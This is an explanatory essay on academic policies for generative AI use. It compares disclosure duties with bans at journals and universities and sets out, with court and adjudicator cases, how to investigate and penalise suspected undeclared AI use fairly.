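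Teachers sometimes mark declared AI use more harshly. An article in Times Higher Education warns that universities "risk punishing honesty, rewarding deception" if they do this. Jeannie Marie Paterson of the University of Melbourne told Kohli that a declaration should not be the only basis for penalising a student who broke the rules, because students who hid the same use would then be better off. This is a problem for the history tutor, whose promise not to mark down declared help covers only permitted help. If a student declares an AI outline, the tutor has to either treat it as a breach or leave the limit unenforced.

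### Authors and reviewers at the AACR journals

The nearest thing to a direct comparison between a ban and a duty to disclose also comes from the AACR. Its journals banned reviewers from using AI in late 2023, while authors could use it if they disclosed it. Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on text submitted to ten of the journals. These are the results for 2024:

| Text | Rule | Share with AI-generated text |
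|---|---|---|
| Authors' abstracts | Disclose | 23% |
| Authors' methods sections | Disclose | 10% |
| Reviewers' comments | Ban | 4.8% |

News reports of the study said that fewer than a quarter of authors had disclosed their use of AI, but the conference abstract gives no disclosure rate. The detector seems sound, since it wrongly flagged 0.22% of abstracts and 0.03% of reviews in text from 2021 to the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT. However, it could not distinguish between passages that AI had written, translated or edited.

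The difference between 23% and 4.8% does not show that the ban cut AI use by four-fifths, because authors and reviewers write different things for different reasons. An abstract is the part of a paper that most people read, and its author may be struggling to summarise years of work in a second language. Reviewers write privately to a few people who mainly want to know what is wrong with the paper.

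Methods sections contained AI text less than half as often as abstracts from the same manuscripts, under the same rule, so the kind of text matters. The share of abstracts with AI text also varied by journal, from 12% at one to 33% at another. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as other authors to use AI, and journals may draw their reviewers from a different mix of countries than their authors. A reviewer who breaks a ban also has more reason than an author to disguise the AI's wording, which would hide some use from the detector.

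Reviewers used little AI even before the ban. The detector flagged 46 reviews in the quarter before the ban took effect. That is about 2.5% of the total if the journals received about 1,800 reviews a quarter in 2023, as they did in 2024. So most of the gap between authors and reviewers probably has causes other than the ban.

Change over time is better evidence of the ban's effect because it compares reviewers with reviewers. Detections fell from 46 to 34 in the next quarter. Evanko and Di Natale call this a drop of more than 50%, but their figures show a drop of 26%.

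Even the 26% fall could be due to chance. If the true rate had stayed the same and the journals had received the same number of reviews in both quarters, chance alone would produce a fall this large about one time in nine. But detections had been rising quickly, so without the ban there might have been more than 46. The most likely explanation is that the ban had a modest effect.

Whatever effect the ban had didn't last. Detections began rising again, and in 2024 the detector found AI text in 348 reviews, an average of 87 a quarter. If Evanko and Di Natale counted these the same way as the earlier ones, that average is nearly double the number before the ban.

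ICML's trial is stronger evidence that a ban can reduce AI use. The randomly assigned ban raised the share of human-written reviews by about 13 percentage points. However, ICML compared its ban with a more permissive rule, not with a disclosure rule. He and Bu couldn't compare bans with disclosure rules either, because only 27 of the journals they studied banned AI, too few to analyse separately. A good test would randomly assign people writing the same kind of text to a ban or a disclosure rule.

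### JAMA's bans on some uses

The JAMA Network has tried disclosure for three years and in August 2026 added bans on some uses. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), a notice from an American standards body for publishing, confirms that the new guidance prohibits certain uses and explains why. RheumNow's summary gives the details:

| Use of AI | Rule for authors |
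|---|---|
| Checking grammar and spelling | Allowed without disclosure |
| Preparing the manuscript, searching the literature, translating | Allowed with disclosure |
| Making charts of results | Allowed if the legend names the software |
| Generating or formatting references | Banned |
| Drafting opinion pieces, letters and online comments | Banned |
| Creating or altering clinical images | Banned, except as a disclosed part of the research |
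| Responding to reviewers and editors | Banned |

At the editors' panel, about a week before the new guidance appeared, Hswen described nearly the same list of bans. The one difference was that Hswen said using AI for references was "discouraged". Editage and RheumNow both list it as prohibited, so an author would be wise to treat it as banned and check JAMA's own table.

JAMA's editors had seen more references to papers that don't exist, and a surge of opinion pieces and letters from people with no expertise in the topic. In the earlier declarations, the odds of declared AI use were 63% higher for letters and 44% higher for opinion pieces (Viewpoints) than for research reports. So despite its low response rate, the disclosure rule had already given some indication that letters and opinion pieces were a problem.

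The bans are easiest to defend where disclosure wouldn't help. A made-up reference is just as false when the author admits that ChatGPT supplied it. A ban is a clear rule, and an editor can easily check for false references by looking them up, but that check wouldn't catch an author who had AI format 40 real ones.

The ban on AI-drafted letters has a good purpose, since a journal prints letters to learn what its readers think, but it will be much harder to enforce. Minge Xie, a former editor of *The American Statistician*, told the panel that journals can neither prevent AI use nor reliably police it and should judge the work on its merits. Xie once received a manuscript that disclosed an AI-generated study design and simulation. It looked complete but lacked depth. An editor can reject a shallow letter for the same reason without finding out whether AI drafted it.

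A ban also has a drawback for JAMA, because authors who still use AI will presumably stop disclosing it. In 2025 an author could admit that AI had drafted her letter and still hope to see it published, but now the same admission would get it rejected. Either JAMA's reviewers already leave their AI use undisclosed, or hardly any of them use AI. Guidance forbids them to put manuscripts into outside AI tools, and even at the journal with the highest rate, only 0.9% declared using AI.

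### Which rule people follow better

People appear to obey bans better than a duty to disclose, but the evidence for the two is hard to compare. In the survey of UK students, 67% of AI users said they would not use AI on an assessment if told not to, according to Times Higher Education. That figure measures intentions, while the evidence from King's is about behaviour, and probably fewer than half of the users there declared anything. The rules also require different things, since complying with a ban means not using AI and complying with a duty to disclose means declaring its use.

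Take 100 students and suppose, for illustration, that 25 would use AI under a ban and 60 under a disclosure rule, with 74% of the 60 staying silent:

| | Ban | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Students who use AI | 25 | 60 |
| Students who break the rule | 25 | 44 |
| Students who report their AI use | 0 | 16 |
| AI users who had help the tutor doesn't know about | 25 | 44 |

The ban leads to fewer breaches and less hidden help, but the disclosure rule produces 16 honest accounts, which the tutor can use to mark the work or improve the assignment. The breaches also differ in seriousness. The 25 students who broke the ban all took help they weren't allowed, while many of the 44 who broke the disclosure rule only failed to mention help that the tutor would have approved.

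Someone choosing between a disclosure rule and a ban therefore has to decide whether she most wants less AI use, honest reporting or fair treatment of the people who follow the rule.

| Outcome | Ban on work done at home | Duty to disclose | Bans on a few uses, disclosure for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less AI use | Some, though often less than people promise | Little or none | Perhaps some for the banned uses, especially those an editor can check |
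| Honest reporting | Almost none, since a report is a confession | Between under 1% and about two-thirds of papers, often with little detail | Likely to be better for permitted uses than for banned ones |
| Fair treatment | Honest people give up help that others still take | Honest people may face suspicion that silent ones avoid | The same risks, but with fewer harmless uses to confess |

None of the evidence suggests that a duty to disclose makes people use less AI, which is unsurprising because the rule permits them to use it. A university that wants less AI use needs a ban, preferably with supervision. A ban that relies on people's honesty will probably reduce use somewhat, but the university will know less about the use that remains.

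Whether writers are treated fairly depends more on the person marking their work than on the rule about AI use. Disclosure can reveal personal information about authors who did nothing wrong. For example, an author who declares that she used AI for translation reveals to reviewers that English may not be her first language, and Mohapatra and Pruthi worry that this could reinforce bias. They suggest hiding declarations of language help from reviewers until the review is over. They also point out that declaring AI use in advance can protect an author if a detector later flags her work.

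The history tutor could borrow the idea by marking the Corn Laws essays before reading the lists, so that a student who translated three paragraphs knows the list can't have affected her mark. The tutor could also replace the blank space with tick boxes for translation, rephrasing, source searches, comments on a draft and "none of these". To hide what she did, a student would then have to tick "none of these", which is a clearer lie than leaving a space blank.

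The form at King's was also mandatory, so the boxes alone probably won't persuade most students. The tutor may do more by reading the class a good list from a previous year, with its writer's permission, and saying that the essay got a first.

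## Handling a suspected breach fairly

Sooner or later, a tutor will suspect that a student's list of AI help is false. She then has to find out what happened in a way that would be fair to an innocent student. Since 2023, students have challenged the results of such investigations in court, and judges have had to decide what schools can do when their rules barely mention AI.

### A handbook that didn't mention AI

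In December 2023, a history teacher at Hingham High School in Massachusetts received a documentary script by two students about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. Turnitin flagged parts of it as AI-written. The teacher checked the revision history and found that the students had pasted in large portions of the script. One of them had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while other students had spent seven to nine hours on theirs. The footnotes cited books that don't exist, including one by "Jane Doe". When staff questioned him, the student admitted copying text from Grammarly.

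The school gave the student a zero for two of the project's six parts and a Saturday detention, but let him start again on a new topic. His parents sued, arguing that the student handbook didn't mention AI. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the judge, Levenson (2024), refused to order the school to raise his grade or clear his record while the case continued. The handbook banned "unauthorized use of technology during an assessment" and presenting another author's language as one's own. Levenson thought these rules plainly covered pasting in a script without credit. The parents' lawyer questioned the detection software, but nobody disputed that the student had used AI, so Levenson didn't have to decide whether a detection score alone would have been enough evidence.

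A father in Hamburg made a similar argument after his son admitted using ChatGPT for an eighth-grade English reading log and the school gave it the lowest grade. He said that nobody had banned AI and that the boy had only checked his wording and grammar. Verwaltungsgericht Hamburg (2025), the city's administrative court, rejected the application for an interim order. It held that pupils must do assessed work entirely themselves unless the school expressly allows a particular aid. The instructions also said "use your own words", and the teacher had told the class not to use AI. The court added that even a grammar check would have broken the rules, because the grade partly depended on grammar.

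Both students had submitted AI text in work that was meant to be their own, so these decisions give little support to a school whose rule on subtler help is vague. Levenson called the issue "not particularly nuanced". The Hingham teacher had allowed AI for brainstorming, so the handbook would have helped her much less if she had accused the student of taking too much of his outline from AI.

### What justifies opening a case

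A detector score is a reason to reread an essay. Of the 23 policy documents in Ansari's sample that took a position on detectors, 16 rejected them, five treated a score only as an indication, and one required staff to use them.

A university in Bavaria used software that flagged an essay by an applicant to a master's course. It told the administrative court in Munich, VG München (2023), that the flag was only an indication and that two academics experienced in judging essays had then checked the text. They found it more polished than they would expect from someone with a bachelor's degree. The applicant had also submitted an essay of a quite different standard a year earlier. The applicant lost the case. According to DFN's *Täuschung durch KI-Einsatz bei universitären Prüfungen* (2024), legal slides from Germany's research network, the software played only a minor part in the decision.

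Such comparisons can mislead, because people can improve a lot in a year or get help from a good editor. The Hamburg teacher had a better comparison, because her pupil wrote a class test on the same book 11 days after handing in the reading log. The test contained many more mistakes and a plainer vocabulary than the log, but even this difference only justified asking him about it.

A low threshold for opening cases can do a lot of harm in a large university. ABC News (2025) reported that the Australian Catholic University had accused about 6,000 students of misconduct, mostly over AI, and that many had done nothing wrong. If each case took staff two hours, the university would have spent 12,000 hours on them, about a year's work for seven full-time employees.

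Before opening a case, the tutor should be able to name the rule the student may have broken and point to some evidence besides the score, such as an invented source. She should also act quickly. UMSU, the student union at the University of Melbourne, describes a student who learned of an accusation four months after submitting the essay, in the middle of the next semester. By then a student may have forgotten why she chose a particular source, and her tutor could mistake the lapse in memory for ignorance.

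### What to tell the student

Students in England and Wales can take complaints about their university to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). According to the OIA's *Casework note*, the university should tell a student in writing what she may have done wrong and why it thinks so. It should give her enough notice of any meeting, show her all the relevant evidence, including detector reports, and tell her who can support her.

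In one case in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), Turnitin flagged an international student's coursework, and the university called the student to a viva, an oral examination on the work, without sharing any of its evidence beforehand. The examiners decided that the student didn't understand the work well enough to have written it, and gave it zero. The student appealed, saying that a long time had passed since submission and that they had used Grammarly, which they believed was allowed because English was not their first language. The university replied that "the grounds had not been met".

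The OIA upheld the complaint. The university had not given the student a chance to explain how they worked on the assignment, and had relied on the viva alone. It had also given no proper reasons for its decision, its choice of penalty or its dismissal of the point about Grammarly. The OIA told the university to offer to reconsider the case, but did not decide whether the student was allowed to use Grammarly.

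A tutor learns very little from hearing only that a student used Grammarly, since at Hingham the program had written much of a script. The tutor should ask which feature the student used and on which sentences, then compare the answer with the rule.

In another case, a panel compared an autistic student's essay with their earlier work but did not show the student everything it had used. The student had already sent in planning notes and explained that the same software had once wrongly flagged another of their essays. The OIA upheld this complaint too. When the university corrected its procedure and reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct.

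### Evidence from both sides

Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviewed the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities. These procedures increasingly rely on declarations, vivas and admissions, with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect. All three kinds of evidence come from the student, so a university needs to record accurately what she says.

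In the case Aformeziem described, the student whose synonym search was treated as an admission of unauthorised AI use was lucky that the university had a full transcript. The OIA read it and found no such admission. The university had also failed to ask for notes and drafts, although its procedure said it would. But the OIA accepted a separate finding of collusion, because an outside tutor had given more help than the university's proofreading policy allowed.

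Invented references are strong evidence, but a student may still be able to explain them. One postgraduate said they had muddled their references because they had used so many sources, and they produced the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university failed the student anyway, relying heavily on the false references. The OIA was concerned that the university had not explained why it found the student's evidence unconvincing, and the university agreed to look at the case again. The Hingham student had no such evidence for the book he cited by Jane Doe.

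When a student clearly admits to using AI, the facts may no longer be in dispute. One student told examiners during a viva that they had used AI to help write a dissertation, which the student had not mentioned on a form that asked about AI. The university gave the dissertation zero, and the student complained that they had received no credit for their honesty. The OIA did not uphold the complaint, because the university had considered draft notes and written responses as well as the admission. The university's policy clearly made unreferenced AI use misconduct, and the student had already learned about the policy in an earlier misconduct case.

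Students have also used detectors against universities. An MBA student complained that the feedback on their dissertation was generic and that a detector had found AI text in the feedback. The university replied that the markers had used a standard template, and the OIA did not uphold the complaint. Universities should listen to students' explanations as carefully as they would want others to listen to their markers'.

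### Who decides

The tutor knows the student's work best but may find it hard to admit a mistake after making the accusation. The University of Potsdam in Germany therefore divides the decision between the examiner and the examination board (Universität Potsdam, 2026). The examiner alone can fail a piece of work and must give the student reasons. In serious cases, such as repeated cheating, only the board can impose a heavier penalty, and it must hear the student first.

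It also helps to assess the quality of the work separately from the accusation. Gimpel's *Masterarbeitsgutachten* presents an anonymised report on a master's thesis, in which the examiner assesses the thesis in the ordinary way and then sets out the evidence of undeclared AI use under its own heading. Gimpel warns that the report is not a legally vetted template, but its layout lets a panel see whether the examiner has evidence of AI use or just dislikes the writing.

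Nobody at Adelphi University in New York made a properly independent decision about an essay by Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism. In November 2024, a professor gave the essay a zero after Turnitin scored it as 100% AI. Newby had worked on it with a tutor from the university's support programme. The professor reported that Newby denied having AI write it but mentioned using Grammarly. Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written.

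The university's academic integrity officer recorded a violation and sent Newby to a plagiarism workshop. The professor then emailed Newby to say that he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision, but that the system seemed to treat students as responsible by default. Newby appealed to the same officer, who refused the appeal two days later.

Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. The professor's email had undermined the accusation, and the officer had not considered the parents' detector results. Newby also did not have the adviser that the code of conduct promised, and his appeal was not meaningful because it went to the person who made the original decision. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court found he had not used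 AI, but Marber found only that the university had no sound basis for its decision.

### The standard and burden of proof

In England and Wales, the OIA expects universities to decide on the balance of probability, which means asking whether misconduct is more likely than not. Adelphi's code set much the same standard. None of the findings below survived on a detector score alone:

| Case | What the written rule covered | Evidence besides any detector score | Result |
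|---|---|---|---|
| Munich application essay | Good scientific practice | Two academics' judgement and an earlier essay | Rejection stood |
| Hingham script | Plagiarism and unauthorised technology | Pasted text, invented books and an admission | Penalty stood |
| Hamburg reading log | "Use your own words", plus a spoken ban on AI | An admission and a weaker class test | Grade stood |
| Adelphi essay | Plagiarism | The student's mention of Grammarly | Finding annulled |
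| OIA dissertation case | Declaring and referencing AI use | An admission and draft notes | Penalty stood |
| OIA Grammarly case | Not reported | A poor viva | Complaint upheld |

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. The OIA puts it on the university, so a student doesn't have to disprove the accusation. German universities also bear the burden, but the courts let them meet it with prima facie proof. *KI in Prüfungen* (Schwarz, 2026) quotes the two conditions for this from a 2025 decision of Germany's Federal Administrative Court. The facts must fit a typical pattern that, in general experience, supports the conclusion that the student cheated, and nothing in the case may make a different explanation seriously possible. If the university can't meet these conditions and the other evidence leaves the matter unclear, the student wins.

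This kind of proof worked well in an older case that Schwarz also cites. A candidate's exam answer matched the examiners' confidential model answer in structure and reasoning, and in places word for word, which was very unlikely unless the candidate had seen it. As the university in the Munich case pointed out, AI text has no original to compare it with. The court still accepted prima facie proof there, and in a later case VG München's *Erfolgloser Eilantrag auf Zulassung zu einem Masterstudiengang* (2024) confirmed that software and an independent check by experienced academics could together supply it. An applicant who writes unusually well without AI then has to persuade the court that she is an exception.

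Asking students to keep drafts has a similar effect. The main argument for it is that only the student can show how she wrote the essay, and keeping a few files takes her almost no effort. Hingham's English department told students to write in assigned Google documents, which recorded their work, and not to paste in text from elsewhere. Students at the University of Trier sign a declaration, the *Eigenständigkeitserklärung* (2026), acknowledging that an examiner with justified doubts can call them in for a conversation to establish the facts.

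The objection is that innocent students have to prove their innocence. Illingworth, in *What UK university AI policies actually do*, studied 96 institutions and found none whose policy said "we trust students". They usually trusted students only if the students declared their AI use, kept evidence and agreed to checks. A student who writes by hand and throws away her notes has done nothing wrong, but she is in a weaker position than a classmate who saves everything.

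The objection is right about missing drafts, but it's a poor reason not to ask for them. Both the autistic student and the postgraduate with muddled references had drafts or notes that supported their accounts. The tutor can invite students to send drafts or notes without treating their absence as evidence of guilt. If she makes keeping drafts compulsory, she should set a small penalty for failing to keep them, separate from any penalty for using AI.

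### Matching the penalty to the help

Penalties for AI misconduct range from a short workshop to the end of a degree. Two students at the University of Kassel in Germany signed statements that they had worked without unauthorised help, one on a master's term paper and the other on a bachelor's thesis in computer science. The university failed both and barred them from retaking the assessment. According to the company Acurio, the administrative court upheld both penalties in February 2026 and ruled that work stops being independent "already with a single undeclared use of generative AI". Schwarz reports that the master's ruling is final but the bachelor's case has gone to appeal.

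The Kassel threshold may be reasonable for deciding whether a student broke a rule, but it would be a bad way to choose a penalty because it treats one undeclared paragraph like a whole undeclared thesis. School regulations in another German state, North Rhine-Westphalia, take more account of how much a pupil cheated. According to Schwarz, who quotes them, a school can order the pupil to repeat the work, or it can fail only the affected parts, or the whole piece if the cheating was extensive.

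The OIA recommends teaching rather than punishing students for minor or first breaches, and expects a university to explain why any lighter penalty would not do. For a first breach on the Corn Laws essay, the tutor's department might use a scale like this:

| What the department establishes | Response |
|---|---|
| She left permitted rephrasing off her list by mistake | A corrected list, with no loss of marks |
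| She knowingly denied permitted rephrasing | A formal warning for the false list, but the mark stands |
| AI wrote one background paragraph | No marks for the paragraph |
| AI supplied the argument before she had a draft | A new argument on unfamiliar sources, written under supervision |
| AI wrote most of the essay | Zero, with one chance to write a new essay for a capped mark |

Universities should be careful about offering lighter penalties to students who admit using AI. Suppose an innocent student thinks there is a 30% chance that a panel will take away all 60 marks for her essay, an expected loss of 18. If the university offers to deduct only 10 marks when she admits using AI, she can expect to lose fewer marks by confessing to something she didn't do. A panel can still give some credit for honesty, but it should first check that the admission fits the other evidence.

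A finding can also have consequences more serious than the penalty. Newby only had to attend a workshop, but his parents learned that a second offence could mean expulsion, according to CBS News. A department that wants to treat a first breach as a chance to learn should therefore decide whether that breach will count against the student later.

### Appeals

An appeal should go to someone who had no part in the first decision. That person should be able to consider new evidence, mistakes in the procedure and whether the penalty was too harsh, and should answer the student's main points. In the OIA's cases, the universities often failed to answer those points when deciding appeals. A student who is told that "the grounds had not been met" doesn't learn why her explanation was rejected.

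American courts mostly review how a school reached its decision. Levenson accepted that the Hingham student had received fair notice and a chance to tell his side, and noted that due process does not guarantee a correct result. Marber could ask only whether Adelphi had acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules. In Germany, the Hamburg court held that judges can fully review whether a pupil cheated, although examiners keep some discretion over marking.

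The OIA usually asks a university to reconsider a case instead of deciding it itself. Help from the OIA or a court can also come late. Newby submitted his essay in November 2024 and won in January 2026, more than 14 months later. A student about to graduate can't wait that long, so a prompt and independent appeal inside the university would help her more than a right to sue.

### A flagged essay and a declaration of "proofreading only"

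Suppose a detector flags most of the Corn Laws essay, and the student has written "proofreading only" in her list of AI help. The tutor lets her use AI to rephrase or translate her own sentences if she lists that help.

Her declaration could mean several things. She might honestly describe heavy rephrasing as proofreading, since one of the proofreaders in Harwood's study changed about one word in four. She might have used AI only for commas, in which case the detector is probably wrong. Or she might be hiding an essay that AI wrote.

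The tutor can estimate how strong the flag is as evidence. Suppose 1,000 students all write "proofreading only", but 700 only corrected their grammar, 200 had AI rephrase their sentences, and 100 had it write the essay. The detector flags 1% of the first group. For the others, the table uses the rates Karr and colleagues found for Pangram, 64% for rewritten text and 97% for AI-written text. Suppose also that 80% of the students who wrote their own essays can produce an earlier draft, and that 20% of the others can produce a convincing fake.

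| What the student did | Students | Flagged | Flagged, with a draft | Flagged, without a draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected grammar only | 700 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Had AI rephrase her sentences | 200 | 128 | 102 | 26 |
| Had AI write the essay | 100 | 97 | 19 | 78 |

Of the 232 flagged students, 225 had more help than they declared, so the tutor has good reason to ask about the list. But AI wrote the essay for only 97 of the 232, or 42%, so the flag alone would not prove the more serious breach on the balance of probability. If the student produces a draft, the chance that AI wrote her essay falls to 15%. If she can't, it rises to 74%, and a panel that convicted every student without a draft would wrongly convict about a quarter of them. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but a missing draft is clearly not enough to settle the case.

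The tutor writes to the student within a week. She attaches the detector report, explains that the list may be incomplete and that AI may have written some passages, and invites her to bring notes, drafts and a friend or adviser. At the meeting, a colleague takes notes. The tutor first asks what the student meant by "proofreading", then how she reached her view of Peel.

The student says she wrote three paragraphs in Spanish, translated them with DeepL and then had Copilot "proofread" the whole essay. She brings the Spanish draft and an English version from two days before the deadline. Both contain the final essay's argument that Peel had doubted the tariffs for years, with the same evidence. The tutor compares them with the final essay and finds many new sentences but no new claims. She records that the student used permitted help and misunderstood what she had to list, asks for a corrected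 list, and leaves the mark unchanged.

If the student had brought no drafts, the tutor could have asked her to explain the argument and show where she found the evidence. If she explained it well, there would be too much doubt to find that AI wrote the essay. If she couldn't explain her main claim and two of the speeches she cited didn't exist, the case should go from the tutor to a panel that doesn't include the tutor. The panel could find a breach over the false references straight away, but to find that AI wrote the essay, it would still have to weigh the student's explanation and say in writing why it didn't believe her.
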